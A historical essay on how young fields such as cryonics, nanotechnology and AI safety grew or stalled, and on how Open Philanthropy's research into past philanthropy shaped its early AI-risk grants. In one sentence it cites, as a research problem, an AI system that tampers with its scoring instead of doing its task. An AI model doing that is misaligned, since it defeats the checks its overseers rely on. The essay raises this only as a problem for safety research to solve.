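The modern animal movement began in Britain, where a clergyman, Arthur Broome, founded what became the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals in 1824. Farm animals became a major concern much later, largely through books. Ruth Harrison's *Animal Machines* exposed factory farming to the British public in 1964 and led to a government inquiry. The philosopher Peter Singer read the book and published *Animal Liberation* in 1975. The campaigner Henry Spira came across Singer's work, founded his own group, and campaigned against the cosmetics company Revlon over its tests on animals. In the 1990s he joined a campaign that won the first major welfare commitments from McDonald's.

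Later campaigns used one victory to win others. In 2008 Californian voters banned some of the tightest forms of confinement for farm animals. The Humane Society of the United States then announced a similar vote in Michigan, and farmers there lobbied for a state ban on a slower timetable to avoid the cost of fighting it. The threat of a vote also brought concessions in Colorado and Ohio.

As far as Muehlhauser could tell, members and small donors paid for nearly all of this, and large philanthropists arrived only recently, so there is no big early funder whose counterfactual impact anyone could measure. The history does show that a movement can grow for decades without one if its ideas attract people cheaply. When Lewis Bollard, who ran Open Philanthropy's farm animal work, asked about 40 of the movement's leaders what had first drawn them in, more than half mentioned *Animal Liberation*.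 Few grants of any size could match that result, although the poll left out readers who did nothing, and some of the leaders might have joined without the book.

Muehlhauser described his notes from a conversation with Bollard as in some ways his primary source for the case. Bollard knew the movement well, but he was also responsible for Open Philanthropy's grants to it, so the case relied partly on the organization's own knowledge.

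## Why did cryonics and molecular nanotechnology stay small, and what did that teach funders of AI safety?

Muehlhauser also wrote about two fields that barely grew despite decades of effort. Cryonics is the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures once medicine can no longer keep them alive, in the hope that future doctors will revive them. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed technology in which tiny machines would build things by placing atoms precisely.

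By the time of his report, cryonics companies had preserved only about 250 people since the 1960s. In 2012 the Canadian medical journal CMAJ quoted an advocate complaining that the group had fewer than 1,000 members after 40 years. Molecular nanotechnology had attracted little money or scientific interest. Many scientists do work called nanotechnology, but most of it is chemistry and materials science.

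### The proposed explanation

Muehlhauser thought cryonics and molecular nanotechnology had made enemies in the same way. Their early advocates wrote for the public and courted the press before they had done much technical work. This annoyed scientists in the closest established fields, which were cryobiology (the study of how cold affects living things) for cryonics and chemistry for nanotechnology. Some resented that ideas with no scientific backing got more attention than their own work, and some wrongly assumed that the attention had brought in a lot of money.

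The advocates made things worse by speaking dismissively of these scientists. The scientists responded with what sociologists call "boundary work", efforts to settle who counts as a real scientist, and kept the newcomers out. This could have seriously hurt the new fields, because cryobiology and chemistry were their most natural sources of researchers and research funding.

Muehlhauser called these patterns "failure modes", but he was very uncertain whether they had much effect on the growth of either field. He acknowledged that the doubtful feasibility of the ideas might fully explain why the fields stayed small.

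### How cryobiologists shut out cryonics

Cryonics began with a popular book, *The Prospect of Immortality*, which Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher in Michigan, published in 1964. According to Song and Dever's *Brain Freeze*, biologists had already frozen and revived sperm, and Ettinger believed that preserving organs and whole bodies was largely a matter of scale. He thought freezing might become standard care at the end of life within five years. Amateurs took up the idea, and in 1967 the Cryonics Society of California became the first group to preserve a person.

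The most detailed account of what happened next is *Cold War* (Darwin 1991). Mike Darwin, who became president of the cryonics organisation Alcor in 1983, described himself as one of the "generals" in the conflict and warned readers about his prejudices. He found that not all cryobiologists were hostile at first. Several accepted research money from cryonicists in the late 1960s, and five sat on the cryonics societies' scientific advisory council in 1969. In July 1968 the cryobiologist Arthur Rowe advised cryonicists by telephone on how to freeze a patient. Rowe later became one of their sternest critics, and often said that reviving a frozen person was like turning hamburger back into a cow.

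By early 1970, according to Darwin, colleagues had pressed all the cryobiologists on the council to resign. The conflict then escalated:

- In the late 1970s the president of the Society for Cryobiology reportedly threatened a boycott of the company that made storage vessels for bodies, and the company stopped supplying cryonicists.
- In 1980 a cryobiologist wrote to California's funeral regulator, urging it to investigate cryonics organisations and stop their activities.
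- In 1981 the society refused membership to a research group because of its ties to cryonics.
- In 1982 the society changed its bylaws so that its governors could, by a two-thirds vote, refuse or expel anyone who promoted freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them.
- In 1985 the society's board voted not to publish two abstracts by cryonicists, although the authors had already presented the work at its annual meeting.

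The bylaw is the best-documented of these. *Society for Cryobiology statements on cryonics* (2010) reproduces the result of the members' ballot, in which about 46% of the society's roughly 395 members voted and 92% of those voters, about 170 people, approved the new bylaws. The clause was still in the society's *Bylaws* (1995). The society removed it in December 2017, and the magazine *Cryonics* (2018) declared that the society was no longer openly hostile.

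Members also approved a policy statement after several drafts. One draft said there was no prospect of reviving a frozen person and that freezing people for a fee was closer to fraud than to faith. Darwin threatened legal action, and the final version said only that freezing a body in the hope of revival was "an act of faith, not science". The objections stated in these versions were to the science and to charging people for it, not to cryonicists' publicity or manners.

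A private letter shows a wider set of motives. Around 1986, Peter Mazur, a director of the society, asked its lawyer how to keep out "body-freezers" without being sued. In the passage Darwin quotes, Mazur gave three reasons: their approach had no scientific validity, media attention to it had repercussions for cryobiologists, and they charged clients money. The letter is good evidence that publicity mattered, since a hostile cryobiologist wrote it in confidence, though he listed the lack of scientific validity first.

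The 1985 vote is the clearest sign that the hostility blocked legitimate research. The two abstracts covered blood replacement and deep cooling in dogs, not freezing people. The society's president and treasurer had defended the paper, and the authors had agreed to leave out their affiliation. The board still voted ten to none, with one abstention, that publication would harm the society. In 1989 its vice-president said on television that peer reviewers had rejected the work as not genuine science, which doesn't match the board's minutes as Darwin quotes them.

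### Problems with the cryonics story

Most of the evidence comes from one side. Muehlhauser took his list of hostile acts mostly from Darwin, and noted that Darwin might be biased. The other accounts aren't fully independent of him. Song, who now works on preserving brains, describes Darwin as a friend and colleague, and the sociologist Grant Shoffstall relied heavily on Darwin's private archive. The society's bylaws confirm the central fact, but the report of the supplier boycott comes from one anonymous manager at the company.

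Darwin's account also gives little support to the idea that cryonicists' disparagement of cryobiologists was part of the cause. He wrote that from the late 1960s to the mid-1970s their criticism was very mild and never personal, although the scientists were already becoming hostile. As a cryonicist, he had an obvious reason to remember it that way. But he was Muehlhauser's main source, and someone who read only Darwin would conclude that the cryobiologists started the hostility.

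Cryonicists also damaged their own reputation. Shoffstall (2016), in *Failed Futures, Broken Promises, and the Prospect of Cybernetic Immortality*, stresses two disasters. The Cryonics Society of New York collapsed in 1974, and in 1979 nine thawed and decomposed bodies turned up in a crypt in Chatsworth, California, where the state's cryonics society had abandoned them. Song and Dever explain that the early groups depended on relatives to pay for refrigeration, and that families usually stopped after a year or two. Three years after the Chatsworth discovery, cryobiologists voted to keep cryonicists out of their society. Members of the public often contacted cryobiologists to ask about cryonics, and any scientific society would have been nervous about being confused with cryonicists.

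A lack of money may also have mattered. Ettinger and Saul Kent, another early cryonicist, believed that cryobiologists would have supported cryonics, or at least kept quiet, if the movement had been rich enough to fund their research. In 1974 a cryobiologist offered to study how well existing freezing methods worked, but the cryonicists couldn't afford it. If Ettinger and Kent were right, cryonics met hostility partly because it was small, which partly reverses Muehlhauser's explanation.

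### Drexler, Smalley and the federal money

The American engineer Eric Drexler started molecular nanotechnology. His popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described "assemblers", machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, and warned that self-copying machines might spread out of control. He had published a short scientific paper on the subject in 1981, but his full technical treatment, *Nanosystems*, did not appear until 1992. So he mostly fits the pattern of seeking a popular audience first.

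The federal government then began to spend heavily on nanotechnology. Muehlhauser writes that the National Nanotechnology Initiative began in 2003 under President Bush, but President Clinton had announced it in 2000. Bush signed a law in December 2003 that made it permanent. Officials largely left Drexler out and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science.

Drexler's most prominent opponent was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering buckminsterfullerene, a molecule of 60 carbon atoms. In 2001 Smalley argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers could never work. He said a machine would have to hold every atom near the reaction site to control a chemical reaction, and its fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit and too sticky to release the atoms they held.

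Drexler replied that his designs did not need such fingers, and that living cells already contain molecular machines that build proteins. Smalley answered that biological machines work in water, which limits what they can make. *Chemical & Engineering News* published the last exchange on 1 December 2003, two days before Bush signed the law. Each man accused the other of putting public support for nanotechnology at risk, and Smalley complained that Drexler's warnings had frightened children.

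The dispute became most public in 2001, 15 years after *Engines of Creation*, when the government was spending large sums on nanotechnology. Smalley himself had urged Congress to fund the field. Chemists may have been more worried that stories of runaway machines would lose them their grants than annoyed by a popular book.

The historian Patrick McCray sees this sort of publicity differently. In *The Visioneers* he groups Drexler with the physicist Gerard O'Neill, who promoted space colonies, as people who did engineering work towards a radical future and, as part of the job, sold that future to the public and to patrons. Publicity may have helped nanotechnology grow without helping the group that began it. Drexler helped to make the word "nanotechnology" famous, but established scientists then took the word and the money, leaving little of either for his own version of the idea.

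Muehlhauser drew on several histories of the field, including McCray's, and on conversations with some of its earliest advocates. He had no publishable notes from those conversations, so readers can't tell how much of his account came from the people the chemists had excluded.

### Could the ideas have worked?

The simplest rival explanation is that scientists ignored both ideas because they didn't work. For cryonics, the evidence for this is strong. According to Song and Dever, nobody has revived a complex organism after the full procedure. A thawed kidney fails even if most of its cells survive, because ice has torn the connections between them. In Darwin's own experiments on cats, waiting 30 minutes after death to start the procedure extensively damaged the connections between brain cells.

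Work on preserving organs for transplant also stalled, even though it had an obvious medical use and established scientists worked on it. Darwin reported that in 1991 Britain's Medical Research Council stopped funding David Pegg's unit, one of the leading groups, because it had made no significant progress in nearly 15 years. Darwin blamed Pegg's lack of motivation. A simpler explanation is that the problem was very hard. If so, cryonics would probably have stayed small even if cryobiologists had been friendly to it.

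The case against molecular nanotechnology is weaker. In 2006 a panel of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how well such manufacturing systems would perform, and recommended experiments. Smalley was therefore more confident than the evidence justified. The field may have lost some research worth doing, though nobody knows whether it would have succeeded.

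The two explanations are compatible. Scientists will resent the publicity given to an idea they think is unworkable and decline to work on it, so the hostility and the slow growth can have the same cause. Both of Muehlhauser's cases combined early publicity with a doubtful idea, so neither shows how much harm the publicity did by itself.

His successful cases suggest that opposition from established fields doesn't always stop a new one. Bioethics grew even though leading doctors opposed it, because it had its own institutes and because courts and commissions wanted its advice. Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology had no similar source of demand. Scientists who oppose a new field can harm it most when they control the only jobs and money available to it.

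### What Karnofsky took from the report

In a February 2018 interview, 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, asked Karnofsky for other lessons from the history of philanthropy (Wiblin and Harris 2018, *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring*). He said that people had come into nanotechnology and, he believed, cryonics and created a lot of hype without building strong connections to scientists, which had made the topics taboo and "impossible to work on in academia". He called this a great example of a mistake that Open Philanthropy did not want to make with AI safety research.

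Karnofsky reasoned that a funder who sets the media against scientists is unlikely to build an academic field, because scientists decide who gets tenure and what counts as a good career. Open Philanthropy wanted such a field for AI safety, with hundreds or thousands of experts who had spent their careers on the problem.

But Karnofsky was more confident than Muehlhauser, whose report he was citing. Karnofsky said the topics could have had a decent scientific foundation, whereas Muehlhauser thought their questionable feasibility might be the whole explanation. Karnofsky also spoke of the harm as something that had happened, though he qualified this with "it looks like". When Robert Wiblin suggested that new fields also make enemies by claiming to matter more than everything around them, Karnofsky agreed this was possible but warned that it was hard to generalise.

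The report probably strengthened an existing view, since Open Philanthropy was already worried in 2016 about media coverage of AI risk. Karnofsky said he was "really glad to know about" the two cases, which is good evidence that he found them useful but weaker evidence that they changed what he did.

### What happened when AI safety became famous

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a popular book on AI safety, in 2014, when very few people were doing technical research on the subject. Events had followed roughly the same order in the two failed fields, but scientists did not shut AI safety out. By the time of Karnofsky's interview, OpenAI and DeepMind had jointly published research on how to teach AI systems what people want.

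For the next few years the field mostly focused on research and recruitment, and large public campaigns were rare until 2023. In March of that year the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic.

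Some AI researchers did react with hostility. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and others who study the present-day harms of AI replied that the March letter hyped imaginary dangers and distracted people from real ones. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed fears of extinction as absurd. Cryobiologists and chemists had made the same complaints about undeserved attention and frightening the public.

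But AI safety stayed in mainstream science despite the critics. No major machine-learning society barred AI safety researchers the way the Society for Cryobiology had barred cryonicists, and the British and American governments set up AI safety institutes within months.

| Field | First widely read book | Response of neighbouring scientists | Did the technology arrive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryonics | 1964 | Mixed at first, then formal exclusion from 1982 to 2017 | No: nobody has revived a preserved person |
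| Molecular nanotechnology | 1986 | Public attacks, and little share of the federal money | No general-purpose assembler by the time of Muehlhauser's report |
| AI safety | 2014 | Sharp public criticism from some, support from others | Yes: AI became far more capable, though the catastrophe that the field warns of has not happened |

The last column probably explains much of the difference. Chemists could point out that nobody had built an assembler. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, critics could still argue that AI would not cause a catastrophe, but they had a harder time calling powerful AI a fantasy. This supports the view that feasibility mattered more than publicity in the two failed fields.

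AI safety also had allies in machine learning. Drexler was arguing with a Nobel laureate in chemistry, while in 2023 some of the most respected people in machine learning were giving the warnings themselves. AI safety had money too, partly from Open Philanthropy, to pay researchers to work on the problem, as Ettinger and Kent had wished cryonics could do.

Karnofsky advised against letting publicity get ahead of the science, and by 2023 there was a good deal of science. The outcome fits his advice, but it may be that the caution made no difference and the success of AI products would have brought the field attention and respectability anyway. Nobody can say what would have happened if AI safety had sought mass publicity in 2018, when machine-learning researchers had less reason to take it seriously.

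Attention surged again in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month, he also said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. It's too early to know whether this will cause a lasting rift. Any rift is more likely to be with the AI companies than with academic scientists. It could do more damage than the cryobiologists' rift with cryonics, because the companies employ many AI safety researchers and own the systems they need to study, whereas the cryobiologists controlled a journal and a list of members.

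## How did the history enter the decision to fund work on AI risk?

AI risk had been a priority at Open Philanthropy for almost two years when Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours in February 2018 what he had learned from cryonics and nanotechnology. Those cases can't explain why Open Philanthropy took up the cause, but the project's earlier work might. Reading about past giving could have drawn staff towards AI risk. Staff could instead have favoured the cause for other reasons and used the past to justify it, or learned from the past how to do the work better.

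### The order of events

| Date | What happened | Use of history |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Karnofsky coded the Casebook's 100 cases and also published a long critique of an AI risk organisation | The Casebook study itself |
| 2014 | GiveWell staff began to investigate AI risk | None stated |
| August 2015 | GiveWell published a short report on the cause | One open question |
| 1 April 2016 | Muehlhauser interviewed Norman Volk about geriatrics | Early research for the study of young fields |
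| 4 April 2016 | Karnofsky published his essay on hits-based giving | One of three reasons for accepting risk |
| May 2016 | Karnofsky announced that AI risk would be a major priority | A reply to doubts about whether early work could help |
| 6 September 2016 | Karnofsky explained how he had changed his mind | "A major factor" in his general outlook |
| 9 April 2017 | Muehlhauser published his report on early field growth | The whole subject |
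| 27 February 2018 | 80,000 Hours published its interview with Karnofsky | Geriatrics as a model for AI alignment |

The dates suggest that interest in AI led to the study of young fields, not the other way round. Muehlhauser spoke to Volk, a former chair of the Hartford Foundation's board, three days before Karnofsky's *Hits-based giving* (2016) came out. The conversation was for an investigation into efforts to grow new or small scientific fields, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Norman Volk* (2016). In his May post, Karnofsky wrote that staff's work on AI over the previous couple of months had included searching for such cases and calling machine-learning researchers. Muehlhauser wrote that he chose cases partly because they resembled the field of AI risk as staff saw it in mid-2016.

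Muehlhauser may well have told Karnofsky about geriatrics that April, a year before his report came out. But Karnofsky had been leaning towards AI risk as a cause since 2014.

### How Karnofsky stopped being a sceptic

Karnofsky described his change of mind in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a long personal document from 2016. In 2007 he met people who later became part of the effective altruism community. They told him about the value alignment problem, the difficulty of giving a very capable AI system goals that match human values, and about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit that works on it. He found the subject fascinating, but hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed the institute's arguments. He assumed the experts had good objections and had not bothered to write them down.

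By 2012 Karnofsky thought he knew the main objection to the institute's worry about AI "agents", which choose actions and carry them out. He thought developers might instead build "tools" that only give people information. He published his critique of the institute that year and also worked through the Casebook. Reading its 100 success stories evidently did not make him an advocate of work on AI risk straight away.

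By his own account, learning more about the experts changed his mind most. He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and got to know people who worked in machine learning. Their colleagues seemed uninterested in the risks, or afraid of looking unserious, without having specific reasons to dismiss them. In June 2014 he wrote that he hoped to make the cause a priority if the lack of activity proved unjustified.

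Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that year and got a great deal of positive attention, though Karnofsky would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack it. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that there was a value alignment problem. None of the AI researchers Karnofsky came across used his argument about tools. Reports from a conference that the Future of Life Institute held in Puerto Rico in early 2015 convinced him that the experts had no hidden objection. He decided that no established field had the relevant expertise. If so, somebody would have to build one. He cited no past philanthropist in his reasoning up to this point.

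Karnofsky brings in the history of philanthropy later in the document, when he discusses what makes a project promising. He used to think that good ideas came mainly from feedback loops, in which people try something, see how it goes and adjust. Work on AI risk has few of these, because people can't learn by trial and error from a global catastrophe. He was surprised to learn from the Casebook and his conversations with foundations that many successes had involved little feedback and had turned out close to what the funder planned. He wrote that his more moderate view of feedback loops made him "less resistant" to the arguments for working on AI risk.

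He considered whether these successes were a few lucky results among many attempts. He doubted it, because so many of them came from a few of the largest foundations. That only partly answers the question, since each of those foundations made a great many grants and would have had some successes by luck.

Karnofsky was also reading history beyond philanthropy. He was impressed by research bodies such as Bell Labs and DARPA, the American defence research agency, which made long-term bets with little competition. He also admired the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who reached views far ahead of his time largely by reasoning. In the published summary, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), Karnofsky called history "a major factor" in his change of outlook, but added that this outlook and his views on AI had influenced each other.

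### The 2015 report

GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) was a "shallow" overview, which staff used to decide whether to look further. The two main dangers it covered were that people might use advanced AI for war or social control, and that they might lose control of a powerful system whose goals conflicted with theirs.

GiveWell relied heavily on Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt as scientific advisers. Amodei, now head of Anthropic, was then a researcher at Baidu, and Steinhardt was a doctoral student at Stanford. They suggested research topics, such as getting AI systems to learn human values and to recognise when their own predictions were unreliable. Amodei also warned that a country might upset nuclear deterrence by automating its military planning.

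Staff saw that early work might be wasted, because other people could do the important research later, when the dangers were closer and easier to understand. But they argued that advanced AI might come sooner than expected, and that a mature research effort could take years to build. In a footnote to Open Philanthropy's copy of the report, they attributed this reasoning to a conversation with Amodei. The argument for starting early first appeared as an adviser's opinion, and Karnofsky later supported it with history.

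The report also contained more direct evidence that money could attract people to the field. The Future of Life Institute had asked for research proposals that year, and about 300 applicants requested nearly $100 million in total. Some were probably attracted mainly by the money, but their response is still better evidence of whether researchers will take up a subject than the history of another field.

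History came up only in the questions for further work. Staff wondered whether funders could adapt approaches from fields such as nuclear weapons policy, and whether they could help relevant fields by paying for doctoral, postdoctoral or fellowship programmes.

### The argument of May 2016

Karnofsky argued for a much larger commitment to AI risk in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*, mainly of senior staff time, which was then scarcer than money. He promised to review the commitment after about a year. He judged the cause by Open Philanthropy's usual three criteria.

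Karnofsky was concerned with "transformative" AI, which he roughly defined as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was moderately confident that the chance of it arriving within 20 years was at least 10%, and much more confident that it was at least 1%. He thought a catastrophic accident was fairly unlikely but could do so much harm that the cause still stood out for its importance.

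**Neglectedness.** Many people worked on AI, but few worked on its risks. Most organisations working on the risks had ties to effective altruism and little contact with mainstream machine learning. The largest private donor, Elon Musk, had moved most of his attention to OpenAI, then a new non-profit laboratory. Karnofsky conceded that AI companies might eventually cover everything he wanted to fund.

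Tractability had long been Karnofsky's "biggest reservation". Transformative AI might be more than 100 years away, and work on a distant and poorly understood technology "could easily be futile".

He answered this doubt in two ways. First, he said philanthropy is good at giving steady support while fields and institutions grow, and he saw "ample precedent" for this in its history. Second, he said researchers could already work on specific technical problems. For example, a system trained to maximise a score might learn to tamper with the scoring instead of doing its task, and researchers could look for designs that avoid this.

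Karnofsky had once put significant weight on the argument that AI would change so much that present-day research would be irrelevant. He said his view had "shifted significantly for two reasons": he now thought transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, and he had had more conversations about technical problems. He did not mention the history of philanthropy in that explanation.

History also supported Karnofsky's choice of a 20-year window. If philanthropy often takes decades to produce results, a funder has to act long before a problem arises, so a technology that may be 20 years away is already urgent. Karnofsky referred to the History of Philanthropy case studies in a footnote to the post, but most of the commissioned studies then available concerned laws and policy groups. He referred readers to his earlier writing on policy work for the slow approach itself. He did not name any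 technical field that a foundation had grown, and staff were still looking for such cases.

The precedents also did little to address Karnofsky's main doubt, which was whether a field can do useful work decades before the problem it studies exists. Early bioethicists worked on dilemmas that hospitals already faced, and the Hartford Foundation could see from the birth rate that the country would have many more old people. Cases like these show that patient funding can build a field, but Karnofsky's list of technical problems was better evidence that useful work could be done so early.

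History mattered more to his fallback argument. He wrote that even if the first research projects proved useless, funding them could increase the number of technically trained people thinking about the risks. That is worth paying for only if funders can make a young field grow, which the precedents support.

### Warnings that came before the cases

In the May post, Karnofsky already expressed much of the caution he later drew from cryonics and nanotechnology. He thought attempts to raise the profile of AI risk had contributed to inaccurate media coverage, which could bring on premature regulation. Researchers who opposed regulation might then refuse to discuss the risks at all. GiveWell had discussed the danger of premature regulation in 2015. Karnofsky also warned that backing research that leading AI researchers did not support could lead people to take the subject less seriously.

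Muehlhauser's report added another reason for the same caution, scientists' resentment of newcomers' publicity. In 2016 Karnofsky worried mostly that researchers would want to avoid regulation. A funder with only that worry might have thought friendly publicity was safe.

Open Philanthropy's main safeguard in 2016 was to talk to AI and machine-learning researchers. Staff approached 35, making a particular effort to find critics, and had 25 conversations. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected and became slightly more positive about the cause. The conversations may have left them too positive, because a few prominent researchers whom staff thought likely to be sceptical had declined to talk.

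### Geriatrics as a model

In Wiblin and Harris's 2018 interview, Karnofsky gave his clearest statement of how history applied to AI. He said a subject can be kept out of universities because professors already have specialities and rarely switch to it, while students don't choose it because there are no professors to teach them. A foundation can solve this by funding professors, students and conferences together, and he gave geriatrics as an example. He then said that Open Philanthropy wished there was "more of a field" around the AI alignment problem.

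The comparison explains why a subject can stay small even if many people would like to work on it. In 2018, machine learning had plenty of talented researchers but few professors who could supervise a thesis on alignment.

The analogy is weaker for the period after the foundation's first grants. Volk had told Muehlhauser that one of the programme's biggest effects was helping researchers win government money, which let many of them stay in geriatrics. But in 2016 Karnofsky thought that government funders interested in AI risk faced heavy constraints. Volk also estimated that the United States needed about 20,000 geriatric specialists and had fewer than 7,000, more than 30 years after Hartford's programme began. Geriatrics requires an extra year of training and pays less than many other specialities. Hartford had built an academic field but had not attracted enough doctors to it, though this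 may matter less for AI safety, which mainly needed researchers.

Karnofsky probably didn't get his methods from the case. In May 2016 he had already listed academic centres, requests for proposals, workshops, fellowships and support for individual researchers. Muehlhauser's list of "obvious" methods a year later was nearly the same, so his finding that these methods often work mainly made Open Philanthropy more confident in a plan it already had. Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, was more cautious. In his talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, he said it was "not a sure thing" that growing the field was the right strategy, but that growth at least gave staff something to measure.

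### Origin, justification or refinement?

The best argument that the decision originated in the history rests on hits-based giving. Karnofsky told Wiblin that the case studies had "definitely pushed" him towards that approach, even though they were cherry-picked, and in May 2016 he called the bet on AI consistent with it. The approach probably did matter, since someone who insisted on proven results would not have funded the cause. But a willingness to take risks doesn't determine which risks to take, and Karnofsky chose AI because of the effective altruists who had brought him the idea, the reception of *Superintelligence*, his technical advisers and his new view of how soon transformative AI might come.

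In October 2024, Open Philanthropy staff compiled a list of their main writings on AI and wrote that funding began partly because they thought AI could be transformative. The list includes no study of past philanthropy, but a list of writings on AI might leave one out anyway.

The documents best support the view that the history served as a justification. Without the precedents, the May 2016 case would still have had its arguments about importance and neglectedness, and Karnofsky's two reasons for changing his mind about early research. He wrote that "a reasonable amount of potential" was enough, given how important and neglected the cause was. He would probably have made the same decision, though with a weaker argument for growing the field as a goal in itself.

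There is also some evidence that the history refined Karnofsky's thinking, but it is mostly his own account in 2018, when Wiblin asked him directly what he had learned from history. Muehlhauser's case studies gave him a clearer account of how scientists turn against a new field and how a foundation can get an academic subject started. Karnofsky had already stated most of the practical advice that followed from them.

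Karnofsky needed a check on the decision, because he admitted that his closest advisers and the effective altruism community might be an "echo chamber". History could have served as that check. But Muehlhauser, who wrote the study of young fields, had been executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Dewey had been a research associate there. Muehlhauser also set out to learn how fields grow, not whether the field of AI risk was worth growing.

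Testing Karnofsky's main doubt would have required finding people who prepared for a technology decades ahead and checking whether their work helped when the technology arrived. Molecular nanotechnology was the closest case in the report, because Drexler had warned about its dangers long before anyone could build it. Muehlhauser and Karnofsky both treated that case mainly as a lesson about publicity.

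## Did the early AI grants follow the methods found in the history?

Most of the grants followed methods found in the history, but they accounted for less than half of the money. Between 2015 and 2019 Open Philanthropy funded nearly every item on Muehlhauser's list of ways to build a young field of research, including a call for proposals, an academic centre, fellowships and workshops. But about three-quarters of the money went to two grants, $55 million for a new think tank at Georgetown University and $30 million for OpenAI. Open Philanthropy did not cite the history to justify either grant, and the history contains no close parallel to the OpenAI grant.

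### The plan in 2017

In his 2017 talk, Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, said "our basic plan is to affect field building". He thought a good outcome was much more likely if, by the time transformative AI arrived, people who had spent their careers thinking about its risks had worked together and criticised each other's ideas for years. He compared this with a future in which it arrives by surprise and there are few such people.

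Dewey described starting an academic field as a chicken-and-egg problem. A field needs professors who can take on students, students who want to work on the subject, and workshops where they can meet, and each is hard to get without the others. Karnofsky later used geriatrics to make much the same point. Dewey based his argument on how machine learning works, where conferences matter more than journals and fellowships are a major source of support for doctoral students, and he didn't mention any past field that a foundation had built.

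He was much less sure about AI strategy, the study of how governments and companies should deal with advanced AI. "We're not really sure how to build this field," he said, because no university department had people with the right mix of skills. Open Philanthropy was making scattered, experimental grants to see who would do good work. Muehlhauser's list was less useful here, since a funder can't endow professorships until there are people who could fill them.

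### The grants

The table compares the methods with the main grants, using the dates and sums that Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures published.

| Method | Grant | Date | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for proposals | Addition to the Future of Life Institute's call | 2015 | $1,186,000 |
| Call for proposals | Future of Life Institute, mainly to run a second call | May 2017 | $100,000 |
| Academic centre | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | August 2016 | $5,555,550 over five years |
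| Academic centre | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, for its work with that centre | July 2017 | $403,890 |
| Support for professors | Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms | July 2017 | $2.4 million over four years |
| Support for professors | Percy Liang, Stanford | 2017 | $1,337,600 over four years |
| Fellowships | Seven doctoral students | May 2018 | About $1,245,000 over five years |
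| Fellowships | Eight doctoral students | May 2019 | About $2,325,000 over five years |
| Workshops | Conference workshop on machine learning and computer security | Undated | $6,771 |
| Policy centre | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown | January 2019 | $55 million over five years |
| Independent or specialist institutes | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 2016 and 2017 | $500,000, then $3,750,000 over three years |
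| Independent or specialist institutes | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | March 2017 | $1,995,425 |
| None | OpenAI | March 2017 | $30 million over three years |

In March 2019, Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected* put Open Philanthropy's total spending on AI risk at over $110 million. By then, the calls for proposals, the Berkeley centre, the professors, the first fellowships and the workshop had received about $12 million, roughly a tenth of that total.

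### The call for proposals

In January 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and the institute invited proposals for about $6 million of it. Open Philanthropy's staff read the applications, concluded that some good ones would go unfunded, and added $1,186,000. Open Philanthropy saw an unusual opportunity for "early-stage field-building", because no one had previously offered grants specifically for mainstream academic work on the subject. Staff also worried that talented applicants who were turned down might lose interest in the field.

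Muehlhauser had not yet begun his study of young fields, so it can't have prompted the grant. But Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) is a useful test of the method. The institute reported that its 37 projects had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers and that grantees had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy's staff thought its money had probably made little difference to these totals, since the call would have gone ahead anyway. About eight projects had been below the cut-off before Open Philanthropy contributed, and six of them were going fairly well.

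The review found that eight of the grants had gone to people or groups in the effective altruism community who might well have done similar work without them. It also found that staff had become more worried about researchers who described their existing work as AI safety to get the money. Such relabeling is a problem for Muehlhauser's conclusion that the obvious methods "often work", because he counted a method as working if the field grew. A field can seem to grow when researchers only rename what they were already doing.

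The call may also have influenced government funders. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, pressed the National Science Foundation (NSF) to use similar language in one of its calls. The NSF had contacted him partly because of an open letter from the institute. Staff concluded that they might have underestimated the influence of academics like Russell on federal research agencies. The Hartford Foundation's grants had similarly helped geriatricians win government money, but on a far larger scale.

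### The Berkeley centre

Open Philanthropy clearly cited its historical research for only one of these grants, the one that launched Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI. *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) gives three reasons for expecting the centre to help build the field. Curious researchers would find it easier to learn about AI safety, committed ones could spend more time on it, and a well-funded centre at a major university would establish the subject more firmly within machine learning. Staff added an impression from Muehlhauser's unfinished study that new academic centres were "a very common part of successful philanthropic efforts to build new fields".

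This is the best evidence that the historical research influenced a grant decision. But staff would probably have made the grant without Muehlhauser's study. They had already discussed funding Russell's work with him several times, and they knew of no mainstream academic of similar standing who was more focused on the risks they cared about.

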